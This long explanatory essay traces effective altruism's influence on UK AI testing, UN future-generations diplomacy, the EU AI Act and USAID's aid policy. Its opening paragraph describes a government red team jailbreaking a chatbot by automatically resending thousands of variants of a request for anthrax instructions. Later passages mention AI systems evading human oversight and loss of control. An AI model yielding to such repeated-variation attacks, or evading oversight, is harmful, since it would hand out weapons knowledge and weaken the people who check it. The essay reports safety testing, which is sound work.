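A red team at the institute tests the safeguards on AI models. *The New York Times* watched four of the staff ask a chatbot for instructions for making anthrax. When it refused, they used a program to send it thousands of variations of the request until one worked. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest model. The team reports what it finds to the model's developer, which tries to fix the problems.

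Testers measure a model's ability by giving it tasks graded by the skill a person would need. Success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025, according to Digital Watch's *UK report quantifies rapid advances in frontier AI capabilities*. techUK (2024) explains that the institute keeps the details of its methods confidential so that developers cannot prepare for them, and publishes only some results. This secrecy is sensible for weapons research, but it means outsiders must take much of the work on trust.

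The institute is not a regulator and cannot demand a model, learn how a company trained it, certify it as safe or stop its release. Its founding paper explicitly left release decisions to others. In September, MPs on the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that the institute had taken almost two months to confirm a request for a meeting.

The institute is well funded. In its founding paper, the government promised to keep annual funding at the taskforce's 2024–25 level until the end of the decade if the need remained. *The New York Times* puts the total backing at £360 million, without giving a period. Even spread over seven years, that would be about £51 million ($69 million) a year, roughly seven times what the American equivalent was due to receive in 2026. Technical staff can earn up to £145,000, and some have turned down pay packages worth millions from AI companies.

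### Labour's new name and missing bill

Labour won the election of July 2024 after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The new government's first King's Speech, which lists planned laws, repeated the promise in vaguer terms. Ministers then delayed the bill. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that in November 2026 the institute still had no legal power to compel companies to share models.

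On 14 February 2025, three days after Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

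Longtermists lost little when the institute was renamed, although many people took the new name as a retreat from safety. Most of the work that ministers gave up was on AI's effects on society, the second of the institute's four original areas, while research on biological weapons and loss of control continued. Critics of effective altruism had complained that it distracted governments from discrimination and other present harms, and the renaming moved the institute further away from those concerns. The institute did keep studying persuasion, and it found in 2025 that chatbots can shift people's political opinions.

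### Findings and quarrels in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it would not release publicly because of its hacking ability. The institute was the only government body outside the United States with early access, and it published its findings within six days. It found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network far faster than the 20 hours a skilled person would need. That month, the ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) passed the warning on to business leaders, telling them in *AI cyber threats* that AI could now do hacking work that used to require rare expertise.

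Other results weakened the case for relying on restricted release. The AI Security Institute found that open models, which anyone can download and modify, were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A company that holds back a dangerous model may therefore delay wide access to the same abilities by only about half a year. The institute also found that agents score higher when testers let them use more computing power, so earlier tests with tight limits may have understated what the models could do.

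Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the institute "highly effective" and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release. The count comes from the annual report of the institute's parent department, and Luke Cavanaugh had recently been a fellow at GovAI, so neither source is fully independent. The institute's tools are better evidence, because several other countries' institutes use Inspect, its free testing software, when they could have chosen something else.

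The institute's dependence on goodwill became a problem in September. On the 9th, Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing for the first time, with a model called Mythos 5.1. Two weeks later it emerged that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the British until American officials had checked them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days from that news until access returned, but for Anthropic the gap was at least a month. Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, reports that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said he was very confident of future access but that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" should be clear-eyed about how long any arrangement would last.

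A British law could not have fully solved this, since an American company under pressure from its own government might sell its models elsewhere. But the law would have given Britain something to bargain with. The nearest thing to the promised bill is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens rules for essential services, data centres and IT providers. In October, ministers said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that they would consider using the bill to protect those services from AI systems that evade human oversight, and would look at how to report near misses. Narayan asked developers not to release systems they could not control, but had no power to make them comply.

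### What survived under Labour

Andy Burnham, who succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026, went further than Sunak by reading a warning from the institute's directors to a committee of senior MPs on 30 November. The directors had written to him the day before that AI companies were using AI to build their next models. They believed, though they were highly uncertain, that on the current course AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Burnham also credited Sunak with founding the institute.

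*We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the Prime Minister's Office, sets out the Prime Minister's four principles: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good. He wants the G20 countries to turn them into a "Manchester Compact" when Britain hosts their summit in November 2027. The Budget added £500 million for model testing, cyber defence, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but the announcement does not give the institute's share.

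| Idea | Sunak's government, 2023 | Labour, by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| State testing of frontier AI | New institute | Kept, with more money |
| Loss of human control | One of four test areas | The prime minister's main warning |
| Bias and discrimination | Part of the tests | No longer a focus |
| Binding rules for developers | Put off until the risks were better understood | Promised in 2024, not passed |
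| International agreement | Bletchley Declaration | Proposed Manchester Compact |

The idea closest to longtermism, that people might lose control of AI altogether, has lasted through three prime ministers, starting with Sunak, but the reasons for believing it have changed. In 2023 the government relied largely on warnings from scientists and company heads. Burnham had three years of test results and a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he thought AI had probably made possible. He told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. A future government that dislikes effective altruism would still have to deal with figures like these.

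## The United Nations and the European Union, 2021 to 2026

In September 2020, on the UN's 75th anniversary, world leaders asked Secretary-General António Guterres how the organisation should deal with future challenges. He responded with the UN report *Our Common Agenda* (2021), which discussed existential risk two years before the Bletchley summit. Diplomats spent the next three years turning parts of the report into a declaration that imposes almost no duties. The first draft of the European Union's AI law had no rules for general-purpose models, but the EU adopted binding ones in the same period.

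### *Our Common Agenda*

Most of the report is about Covid-19, poverty, climate change and reform of the UN. A short passage on major risks says that with nuclear weapons, "humanity acquired the power to bring about its own extinction". Guterres thought new technology, climate change and diseases from animals had made "extreme, global catastrophic or even existential risks" possible in several ways, and he wanted the UN to define and identify them better.

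The section on future generations begins with the estimate that 10.9 billion people will be born this century, mainly in Africa and Asia. The envoy Guterres proposed would represent people born over the next hundred years, which is a long time in politics but much shorter than the billion years Greaves and MacAskill consider.

Guterres could set up a research unit or publish a report himself, but he needed governments for nearly everything else. Much of the text therefore lists things that states "could" do.

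| Proposal in 2021 | What states agreed in September 2024 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A Declaration on Future Generations | Adopted it | Review due in the session that opens in September 2028 |
| A Special Envoy for Future Generations | "Take note" of the proposal | On hold, without a budget |
| A report on global risks every five years | A general promise of better risk analysis | First report published in July 2025 |
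| A Futures Lab to study long-term effects | A general promise of more foresight in the UN | A network of such work across UN bodies |
| An Emergency Platform, triggered automatically by a global crisis | A promise to strengthen the response to "complex global shocks" | Guterres had promised procedures by December 2025 |
| A new role for the Trusteeship Council, which once oversaw decolonisation, as the voice of future generations | Not in the declaration | Blocked by 2022 |

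### Toby Ord and the Simon Institute

Guterres's office asked Toby Ord to contribute as an outside expert. Ord stressed that "future generations" does not just mean young people, and that international institutions should prepare for risks worse than Covid-19, including existential ones. Both points are in the report, which deals with young people and future generations separately. Ord's Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative profile, *Dr Toby Ord*, lists the UN among the bodies he has advised. He had also written a short essay, *Existential risks to humanity* (2020), for the UN's Human Development Report.

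The most specific claim about his influence comes from the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a think tank founded in Geneva in 2021 to connect longtermist researchers with the UN. The institute wrote in a review of its first year that Ord and people from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute had used personal contacts in Guterres's office to help introduce two concepts into the report, "existential risk" and "intergenerational global public goods". The Simon Institute was allied with these people and was trying to raise about $4 million at the time, so it had reasons to present the report as a success.

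The UN's own records partly support the claim. Its *Acknowledgments and selected references* lists Ord's book *The Precipice* under general reading, not written contributions, and warns that inclusion is not endorsement. The report's wording on extreme risks also resembles that of *Future Proof*, published two months earlier. Ord probably helped get the term "existential risk" into the report. The wider idea of global public goods was much older, and the UN's list includes a 1999 book on it.

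The Simon Institute was too new to have had much effect on the 2021 text. It raised about $156,000 in its first year. It asked the movement's EA Funds for roughly $600,000 and got $46,000, mainly because the funders worried about its short record and the harm that clumsy lobbying might do. Its staff organised workshops and a dinner for senior diplomats at a meeting on biological weapons. The dinner cost at most $7,000. A grantmaker told the staff it would have been worth about $50,000, though no one reported that it changed any policy.

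Talk of existential risk put some diplomats off. They asked why they should spend time on unlikely events when so many dangerous things were already happening. The Simon Institute decided to work on risk in general, partly to avoid seeming partisan. It then turned to the negotiations that followed *Our Common Agenda*. It considered 17 of that report's 69 proposals directly relevant to longtermist goals. Open Philanthropy's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance* records a later grant of $1,461,194 over two years under the funder's AI programme. According to Digital Watch's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*, the institute now works on diplomacy about frontier AI.

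By the end of 2022 UN officials were distancing themselves from the movement. Lynch (2022) reported in *In short, longtermism has arrived* that they traced the concern for future people to the UN Charter and hundreds of General Assembly resolutions. One official pointed out that the Futures Lab would plan five to ten years ahead, not thousands. FTX's collapse in November gave the officials a good reason to play down any connection, but they were right about the history.

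### Older sources of the idea

The UN Charter of 1945 opens with a promise to save "succeeding generations from the scourge of war". At Stockholm in 1972, governments extended this concern to the environment, declaring that people had a responsibility to protect it for present and future generations. The Brundtland commission on environment and development complained in 1987 that people were using up their descendants' options. United Nations University's *Coming soon* notes that the commission had also floated an idea similar to the envoy. The climate convention of 1992 is a binding treaty, but its principle on future generations uses the word "should". UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, adopted a declaration on responsibilities towards future generations in 1997, and Guterres's predecessor proposed a representative for them in 2013.

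Some countries went further at home. Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993. Wales's Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015, the model for Lord Bird's bill in London, is stronger because it requires public bodies to set long-term objectives and take all reasonable steps to meet them. An independent commissioner can review their work and make recommendations, which the bodies must follow unless they have a good reason not to or choose another way to achieve the same goal. The commissioner cannot fine them or overturn their decisions.

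None of this depended on effective altruism, and much of it is older than the movement. Guterres also received advice on future generations from the UN Foundation, a charity that supports the UN, which submitted *Future Thinking and Future Generations* (2021), and from eight young fellows he had invited, who wrote their own proposals. Longtermists mainly added an emphasis on extinction and dangerous technology, so the best test of their influence is what happened to those two subjects after 2021.

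### The declaration of September 2024

Ord also tried to shape the declaration. He wrote a brief supporting it, *Toward a Declaration on Future Generations* (2023), with Thomas Hale, Finlay Moorhouse and Anne-Marie Slaughter. The brief came out 20 months before leaders met in New York.

The United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) defines future generations as "all those generations that do not yet exist", the distinction Ord had asked for, and sets no time limit. But its 13 pledges cover nearly everything the UN already does, including gender equality, migration, physical education and the return of looted art. It does not use the words "existential" or "extinction", or mention artificial intelligence by name. The closest passages are promises to manage the risks of new technologies and to prepare for "future global shocks".

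Negotiators also removed a pledge to seek "a safer world without nuclear weapons", which had appeared in one United Nations draft of the declaration. The final text has only a pledge to promote peace and security. In the main agreement from the same summit, published in the United Nations' *Pact for the Future, Global Digital Compact and Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), leaders do warn of "rising catastrophic and existential risks, many caused by the choices we make" and promise to advance the goal of a world free of nuclear weapons. The warning is in the preamble, however, and commits nobody to any action.

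The United Nations' *The Pact for the Future* (2024) is a resolution that the General Assembly adopted without a vote. Such resolutions are recommendations to states, so no court can hold governments to their "pledge" to reduce inequality. Two clauses of the declaration have more practical force because the Assembly can give instructions to the UN itself. In them, the Assembly "decides" to hold a high-level meeting during its 83rd session, which opens in September 2028, and "requests" a progress report from the Secretary-General.

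The clause on the envoy is weaker than either, because it only "takes note" of the proposal, which means acknowledging it without approving it. Eco-Business' *The United Nations wants to appoint a special envoy for future generations* incorrectly reported that the declaration recommended an envoy and acknowledged the "rights" of future generations. The declaration refers throughout to their "needs and interests".

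### The missing envoy

A few weeks after the summit, one of Guterres's senior officials announced that an envoy would be appointed "in the coming weeks". By July 2025 officials had finished the job description and budget proposal, but the governments on the UN's budget committee had already refused to fund the post, and it was missing from the proposed budget for 2026. The UN was looking for cuts of about 20 per cent, largely because the United States had withdrawn funding. The UN's official progress page, *Paragraph 32(a)*, describes the appointment as "temporarily on hold". In *How a Special Envoy for Future Generations Could Help Rescue UN80*, Adam Day of United Nations University called the refusal a mistake and argued that an envoy could help governments decide which of the UN's thousands of tasks to keep. Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, so the decision will probably fall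 to his successor.

*Future Generations in Global Governance* (Tilbury, 2026) describes two quieter efforts that have continued: a planned network of officials responsible for future generations across UN bodies, and a group of supportive governments convened by Jamaica and the Netherlands. Daniella Tilbury, a former commissioner for future generations in Gibraltar, thinks this routine work may matter as much as the envoy. Nobody has yet linked it to a changed decision.

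The risk report is the idea from 2021 that has most clearly survived. IISD's *Inaugural Report Identifies AI, Frontier Tech as Top Risks in 2025-2031* summarises the first edition, which is based on a survey of more than 1,100 people in 136 countries. Respondents thought harm from AI and other new technologies was the most likely risk up to 2031, and a new pandemic the most likely from 2032 to 2039. Longtermists also worry most about these two risks. But the survey measures opinion rather than danger. It lists 11 risks as the most important and least prepared for, and most of them, such as pollution and disinformation, do not threaten human survival.

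### How general-purpose AI entered the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, sorted AI systems by their intended use. Software that ranked job applicants, for example, would count as high-risk, and its maker would have to test and document it. Large language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3, which was already on sale, had no single intended use. A developer could sell a model to thousands of companies and leave each company responsible for what it built with it.

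The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, asked the EU in 2021 to close this gap, and its small Brussels team kept lobbying for the change. The institute shares many of effective altruism's concerns, and Jaan Tallinn is one of its founders, but its largest donor is Vitalik Buterin, a creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, not Open Philanthropy.

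Negotiators changed the treatment of these models several times.

| Date | Who | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | European Commission | No special rules |
| November 2021 | Slovenia, chairing the governments' talks | Exempt unless someone puts it to a regulated use |
| May 2022 | France, in the same role | Some high-risk duties for the developer |
| December 2022 | The governments together | Similar duties, with details left for later |
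| June 2023 | European Parliament | A separate set of duties for "foundation models" |
| December 2023 | Final agreement | Duties for all such models, and more for the most powerful |

ChatGPT helps to explain why the rules became so much stronger in 2023, but it cannot explain how the subject entered the law, because it came out six days before the governments agreed their position in December 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. A dozen members of the European Parliament working on the Act replied in a letter that they found parts of the institute's letter alarmist, but they agreed that very powerful AI needed political attention and promised rules for it.

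In April 2023 the AI Now Institute and more than 50 researchers, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of longtermism, also urged the EU to regulate general-purpose AI. They were worried about bias, privacy and the power of large companies. The Parliament could therefore have reached a similar position even if no one had mentioned extinction. The Future of Life Institute's strongest claim to influence is that it raised the problem early, when few politicians had heard of these models.

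Companies lobbied for lighter rules. *Time* reported that OpenAI had argued to EU officials in 2022 that its general-purpose systems were not in themselves high-risk. The most serious opposition came in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for general-purpose models with codes of conduct that would at first carry no penalties. France and Germany feared that the law would hold back their own developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, while American rivals pulled ahead. A former French digital minister was advising Mistral. The talks nearly failed, but a compromise that December put light duties on most developers and heavier ones on a few.

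### The threshold of 10²⁵ operations

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model presents "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this if training the model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example is well above the European threshold.

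The developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model passes the threshold, or after learning that it will. The developer may argue that the model is an exception to the presumption, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, for instance because it has a large number of business users, and can change the threshold as technology develops. A company can still sell a model that passes the threshold.

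The AI Act's articles require every developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data, with some exemptions for open models. The developer of a model with systemic risk must also run tests that include simulated attacks, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

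The language closest to longtermism is in the Act's recitals, which introduce the law and help courts interpret it but create no duties. Recital 110 mentions models that might copy themselves and control problems arising from alignment with human intent. The articles define systemic risk much more broadly, to include large effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society. A developer could not ignore loss of control under that definition, but the articles do not name it as a danger that developers must study.

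### The code of practice and the 2026 amendments

The July 2025 code of practice filled this gap. Independent experts drafted it for the Commission, with comments from about 1,000 participants. Its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most powerful models, requires signatories always to assess four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

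Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the groups that wrote the chapter. The vice-chairs included Markus Anderljung of GovAI and Nitarshan Rajkumar, the first frontier AI researcher in Britain's technology department. Researchers from the field that effective altruist donors had helped to build therefore worked directly on the wording, as they had in London, but they still had to persuade companies, governments and civil society groups to accept it.

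Companies do not have to sign the code, but they must comply with the Act. A company that signs can use the code to show that it complies, while one that refuses has to show this some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, objecting that the code went beyond the law.

That same month, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in applying the Act. The Commission refused, but in November it proposed amendments to delay parts of the law. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that the final version postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The first draft of the Act had centred on those systems and had no rules for general-purpose models, but the duties for general-purpose models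 have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Act ranks well above anything at the UN on the grades of influence, because it has binding wording, a regulator and fines. It is less clear how much the movement influenced the Act. People who worried about catastrophe probably had some influence on the threshold, because there would be little reason for a rule aimed mainly at bias or copyright to single out the models that took the most computing power to train.

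### A commissioner for intergenerational fairness

The EU also has a politician responsible for the future. Glenn Micallef of Malta has been commissioner for intergenerational fairness, youth, culture and sport since December 2024. On 4 March 2026 the Commission adopted his strategy, which has three parts:

- **Fair policymaking** includes more use of foresight and a "Youth Check", which screens major proposals for their effects on young people.
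- **Fair opportunities** covers education, jobs, housing and health care, and mentions inheritance tax as something that affects how wealth passes between generations.
- **Fair places** is about regions in decline.

The Commission also promised an index of fairness between generations and a progress report in early 2028. These commitments concern its own procedures. The strategy is not a law and places no obligations on companies or on national governments, which largely control housing policy and inheritance tax.

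Tilbury, who advises the Commission, contrasts this progress with the lack of progress on the envoy and credits the EU with turning the UN declaration into a strategy and a named commissioner within 18 months. The strategy did follow the declaration, and the Commission presents it as a contribution to the Pact for the Future. But Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had promised a commissioner for the subject in July 2024 and named Micallef on 17 September, five days before the UN adopted the declaration.

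Micallef's work shares little with longtermism except its vocabulary. His strategy is mostly about Europeans who are already alive, especially young people, whom Ord had asked the UN not to confuse with future generations.

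## Cost-effectiveness and lead poisoning in foreign aid, 2020 to 2026

Many effective altruists care most about people who are poor or ill today. The part of government they most wanted to influence was foreign aid, especially the US Agency for International Development (USAID), historically the world's largest aid provider. Between 2020 and 2024 a group of economists, some of them with funding from Open Philanthropy, pushed the agency to compare its programmes by results per dollar. The second Trump administration dismantled USAID in 2025, and some of the same economists spent that year looking for private donors to save the best of the cancelled programmes.

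### Results per dollar

USAID's *Cost-Effectiveness* (2024) defines cost-effectiveness as the change a programme causes in an outcome, for a particular group of people, per dollar spent. The change is measured against what would have happened without the programme, so an agency cannot take credit for a decline in deaths that was already under way.

Suppose an agency has $10 million to prevent deaths among young children in a region where 10 in every 1,000 die each year. It can pay for home visits by nurses or for a vaccine. (The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.)

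| | Home visits | Vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per child | $50 | $5 |
| Children reached | 200,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Deaths per 1,000 with the programme | 8 | 9.5 |
| Deaths averted | 400 | 1,000 |
| Cost per death averted | $25,000 | $10,000 |

The visits do four times as much for each child, but the vaccine saves two and a half times as many lives for the same money. If every child who is saved lives another 50 healthy years, the visits cost $500 per year of healthy life and the vaccine costs $200. Measuring cost per healthy year allows comparison with programmes that help older people or prevent disability.

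Adding a component to a programme can also lower its cost per result. In Rajasthan, India, a charity held regular immunisation camps in 30 communities, and in another 30 it also gave families a bag of lentils for coming. Full immunisation was three times as common with camps alone as without them, and six times as common with camps and lentils. Each camp had a large fixed cost, so the bigger turnout lowered the cost per immunised child.

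USAID used this method only to choose between ways of reaching a goal that Congress or its country offices had already set. Effective altruists usually also rank the goals themselves by scale, neglectedness and tractability. USAID's narrower version was easier for officials to accept because nobody had to argue that health mattered more than education.

### What came from development economics

Most of these ideas are older than effective altruism. In Statecraft's *How to Fix Foreign Aid*, Dean Karlan, who became USAID's chief economist, dates the rise of randomised trials in development economics to the mid-to-late 1990s, more than a decade before Giving What We Can was founded. Karlan, an academic economist, founded Innovations for Poverty Action, a nonprofit that runs such trials. According to Vox, the economist Michael Kremer, who later won a Nobel prize, co-founded Development Innovation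 Ventures (DIV) inside USAID in 2010. DIV gave small grants to test new ideas and larger ones to expand those that worked.

In 2015, DIV also launched USAID's comparisons of aid programmes with cash. USAID's *Cash Benchmarking* (2022) explains that a programme should do more good than giving households the same amount of money. In *Cash versus Kind*, McIntosh and Zeitlin (2023) compared a child nutrition programme in Rwanda with cash of equal cost, $124 per household. Neither improved the main measures of children's health within a year, but the cash raised household consumption significantly more. Devex's *New study shows benefits, limits of cash transfers* reported that in a second trial, business knowledge was the only outcome on which young people who got job training did better than those who got cash.

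The proposal for a central office came from the Center for Global Development (CGD), a think tank. In *Establishing USAID as a Leader in Evidence-Based Foreign Aid*, CGD's Rose (2020) recommended an evidence unit reporting directly to the head of USAID and more work on comparative cost-effectiveness. CGD had received $3 million over three years from Open Philanthropy, which liked its focus on evidence and its openness. But CGD had other large funders, including the Gates Foundation, and any development economist might have made the same suggestion.

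### Open Philanthropy's aid-policy grants

Open Philanthropy started a programme on aid policy in 2022 to increase aid from rich countries and improve its use. Devex's *Open Philanthropy launches programs for South Asia, global aid work* put the planned budget at $20 million to $30 million a year, possibly rising to $100 million or more. Actual spending seems to have been much lower. Coefficient Giving's *Global Aid Policy* reports more than 50 grants totalling over $30 million, to groups that include conservative supporters of aid in the United States and Europe.

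Good Ventures' *Center for Global Development — Staff for USAID Chief Economist* records a grant of $1,411,409 in September 2022 for the Center for Global Development (CGD) to hire, train and support two fellows in the chief economist's office for two years, or about $350,000 per fellow per year. CGD placed them through the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, the law under which Ben Buchanan had moved from Georgetown to the White House.

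DIV received a much larger sum, $45 million, in January 2023, when *Announcing the Awardees for Our $150M Regranting Challenge* (Smith, Oehlsen and Berger, 2023) named it as one of the winners of a competition among grantmakers. Of this, $42.5 million was for USAID itself, according to Open Philanthropy's *Development Innovation Ventures — Scaling Up Global Health Interventions*. DIV expected a budget of about $40 million for the following fiscal year, so a private foundation had roughly doubled one year's money for a government programme. Kremer and his colleagues had been running DIV for more than a decade by then, and Open Philanthropy was paying to expand work it already admired.

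### The chief economist's office

Karlan took office on 15 November 2022. His office opened the following July and grew to about 30 people, in an agency of 13,000. He described it as a consulting unit, and he could not order anyone to follow his advice. The office's strongest formal power was to comment on awards of over $100 million before the agency's leaders approved them. Congress had also already assigned most of the money to particular subjects and countries. By his account, these earmarks added up to 150 to 170 per cent of USAID's funds, because one dollar could count towards two of them.

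Karlan thought committees were a large part of the problem. When ten officials each had a good idea, they tended to fund all ten, although some were bound to be much better than others. His office suggested starting from the option with the best evidence and asking anyone who preferred another to show that it could do better. For raising household incomes, that option was often cash or the "graduation" approach, which combines cash or livestock with training, savings and mentoring. In education it was a teaching method, because there is little evidence that cash alone improves learning.

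The office says it moved $1.7 billion towards programmes with strong evidence behind them. This is a large sum for 30 people to influence, though it is under 3 per cent of the $64 billion that the United States spent on foreign aid in 2023 alone. The figure also does not measure what the money achieved.

USAID's *Lessons from Using Cost-Effectiveness Evidence in RFSAs* (2026), a revised version of a 2024 analysis by the office, forecasts that the office's advice on food programmes in Madagascar, Somalia and Mozambique would raise household consumption by $11 million to $26 million in the first year after the programmes ended. The forecast is cautious in leaving out later benefits, but generous in its assumption about costs in Madagascar. The office assumed that a programme designed there without its help would have cost $3,200 per household, the cost of a pilot in Somalia, compared with $1,250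 for its own design. Under the method behind the lower forecast, Madagascar's gain is $8.3 million before any allowance for setbacks, but it would have been about $1.1 million if both designs had cost $1,250.

In October 2024 USAID published papers that made cost-effectiveness and direct cash part of its official thinking. Its *Direct Monetary Transfers for Development Outcomes* (2024) called for cash to become "a core element of its development toolkit". According to Devex's *USAID's push to make the most of every dollar*, Isobel Coleman, one of the officials behind the push, had been chief operating officer of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households. The papers came out a month before the election, so the agency had almost no time to act on them.

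### The Partnership for a Lead-Free Future

USAID and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, launched the partnership in New York on 23 September 2024. It aims to end childhood lead poisoning in developing countries by 2040. Pure Earth, a nonprofit that works on toxic pollution, counted 26 countries and 38 organisations at the launch. First Lady Jill Biden thanked Open Philanthropy for being "at the forefront of the fight", according to The American Presidency Project's *Remarks by the First Lady at an Event to Launch Partnership* (2024).

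Lead damages children's developing brains, often with no obvious symptoms. Hürriyet Daily News' *WHO urges action on lead poisoning dangers* (2026) reported a World Health Organization (WHO) figure of 815 million children, more than one in three, with at least 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, the level at which WHO recommends action. The number of deaths is much less certain. Speakers at the launch used an estimate of 1.5 million a year, a later Devex article said nearly 1 million, and WHO's *Countries move to accelerate action against lead poisoning* (2026) says that lead contributes to more than 3.5 million. Most of the deaths are from heart disease or strokes in adults, so researchers have to infer lead's share from statistical models.

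The partners pledged $150 million. The Clinton Foundation's *Toward a World Where All Children Grow Up Free From Lead Exposure* says the money is to last until 2030. Spread over six years, it adds $25 million a year to the roughly $15 million donors had been spending, nearly tripling the annual total. RTI International, a research organisation, described the pledge as ten times what donors had been spending each year, but that compares the six-year total with a single year's spending. Open Philanthropy raised $104 million of the pledge from several donors, according to the Center for Global Development, and most of the $150 million was expected to go directly from funders to governments and charities rather than through the secretariat at UNICEF.

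Much of the work is getting governments to make and enforce rules, which is why it can cost so little. The partnership plans to measure lead, regulate it, replace it with safer materials and enforce the changes. Bangladesh's action against lead in spices cost about a penny per person, according to Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors. But as of October 2026, WHO had confirmed binding controls on lead paint in fewer than half of all countries, according to allAfrica's *WHO Urges Faster Action to End Lead Exposure* (2026).

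Work on lead poisoning is probably the movement's clearest contribution to aid policy. Pure Earth and others were already working on it, but Open Philanthropy chose a problem that most donors ignored and raised over two-thirds of the partnership's money. That funding also made the partnership less vulnerable when USAID closed. Devex's *Cracking the code on what's poisoning millions of children* later reported that the partnership included 30 governments and that the Gates Foundation was among its backers.

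### The cuts of 2025

Donald Trump froze foreign aid soon after he returned to office in January 2025, and his administration later cancelled more than 80 per cent of USAID's programmes. Karlan had expected to keep working, since officials in Trump's first term had also wanted better value for money. He resigned by email on 25 February (NPR 2025). His office closed with the agency. DIV also shut down, and Open Philanthropy ended its grant and recovered the unspent money.

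Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, defended the closure by saying that aid had rarely met its development objectives. Karlan replied that nobody had checked, and that the planned 90-day review collected no data on what any programme had achieved. The cost-cutting team known as DOGE counted every cancelled dollar as a saving. Karlan compared this to a household that stops buying food and records the whole grocery bill as a gain. He also doubted that better evidence would have saved the agency, because its critics mostly objected to what the programmes were for.

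Former staff of DIV and the chief economist's office then carried out the kind of review he had in mind. Their effort, Project Resource Optimization (PRO), began with two foundations that wanted to keep the most important programmes going. Rosenbaum describes in *How to Triage Billions in Aid Cuts* how he and his co-lead, Caitlin Tulloch, narrowed the government's public list of 2024 aid spending to a little over 600 projects that provided well-tested treatments in poor countries. They asked the charities running these projects what they delivered, to how many people and at what price. They then made rough estimates of cost-effectiveness and persuaded many charities to ask for less. Helen Keller Intl, for instance, cut a nutrition programme in Nigeria from $7 million a year to $1.5 million.

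By September 2025 donors had given over $110 million to about 80 projects, enough to fund each for another year. DIV Fund's *Project Resource Optimization* now reports more than $140 million for over 90 projects, reaching 42 million people in 37 countries. But "people reached" is a weak measure. Center for Global Development's *PRO Initiative Reaches Funding Milestone for about 80 Projects* (2025) counted 41 million people, of whom over 35 million would have access to basic health services, whether or not they fell ill, and 1.35 million would be treated for malnutrition.

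Rosenbaum said that the first donors to move money tended to be close to effective altruism, and that they acted faster than he had expected from people "notorious for running 8,000 models" before deciding. He singled out Founders Pledge and The Life You Can Save. According to Beaty (2025), in *Private donors raise more than $125M to fund aid programs*, GiveWell spent $34 million in direct response to the cuts, but only $1.9 million of that went to a PRO project. All the emergency funds together had raised about 0.2 per cent of a year's American aid by then. Karlan pointed out that some donors had a good reason to be reluctant, because a government may feel freer to cut again if philanthropists replace the aid it cuts.

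DIV has since reopened as a private nonprofit with $48 million and hopes to give away $25 million a year. It now houses PRO. Kremer, DIV's scientific director, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A division of USAID relaunches as a nonprofit* that private money was "only filling part of the gap".

### Can a government use a charity's rankings?

Researchers can test a vaccine by giving it to some villages and not others, but much of what governments do, such as running a finance ministry, is hard to test this way. An agency that funds only what it can measure may therefore neglect tax systems, courts and economic growth, which could matter more in the end. The Center for Global Development's *Cost-Effectiveness is Not Enough. Aid Must Be Transformational* warns that the aid cuts will bring demands for still more proof before anyone spends money.

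Charity rankings can be unreliable even for simple treatments. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) describes how Giving What We Can had to revise its estimate for deworming pills in 2012 after errors were found in the figures behind it. One effective altruist interviewed for the paper called the large expected values in longtermist arguments "kind of like magic numbers".

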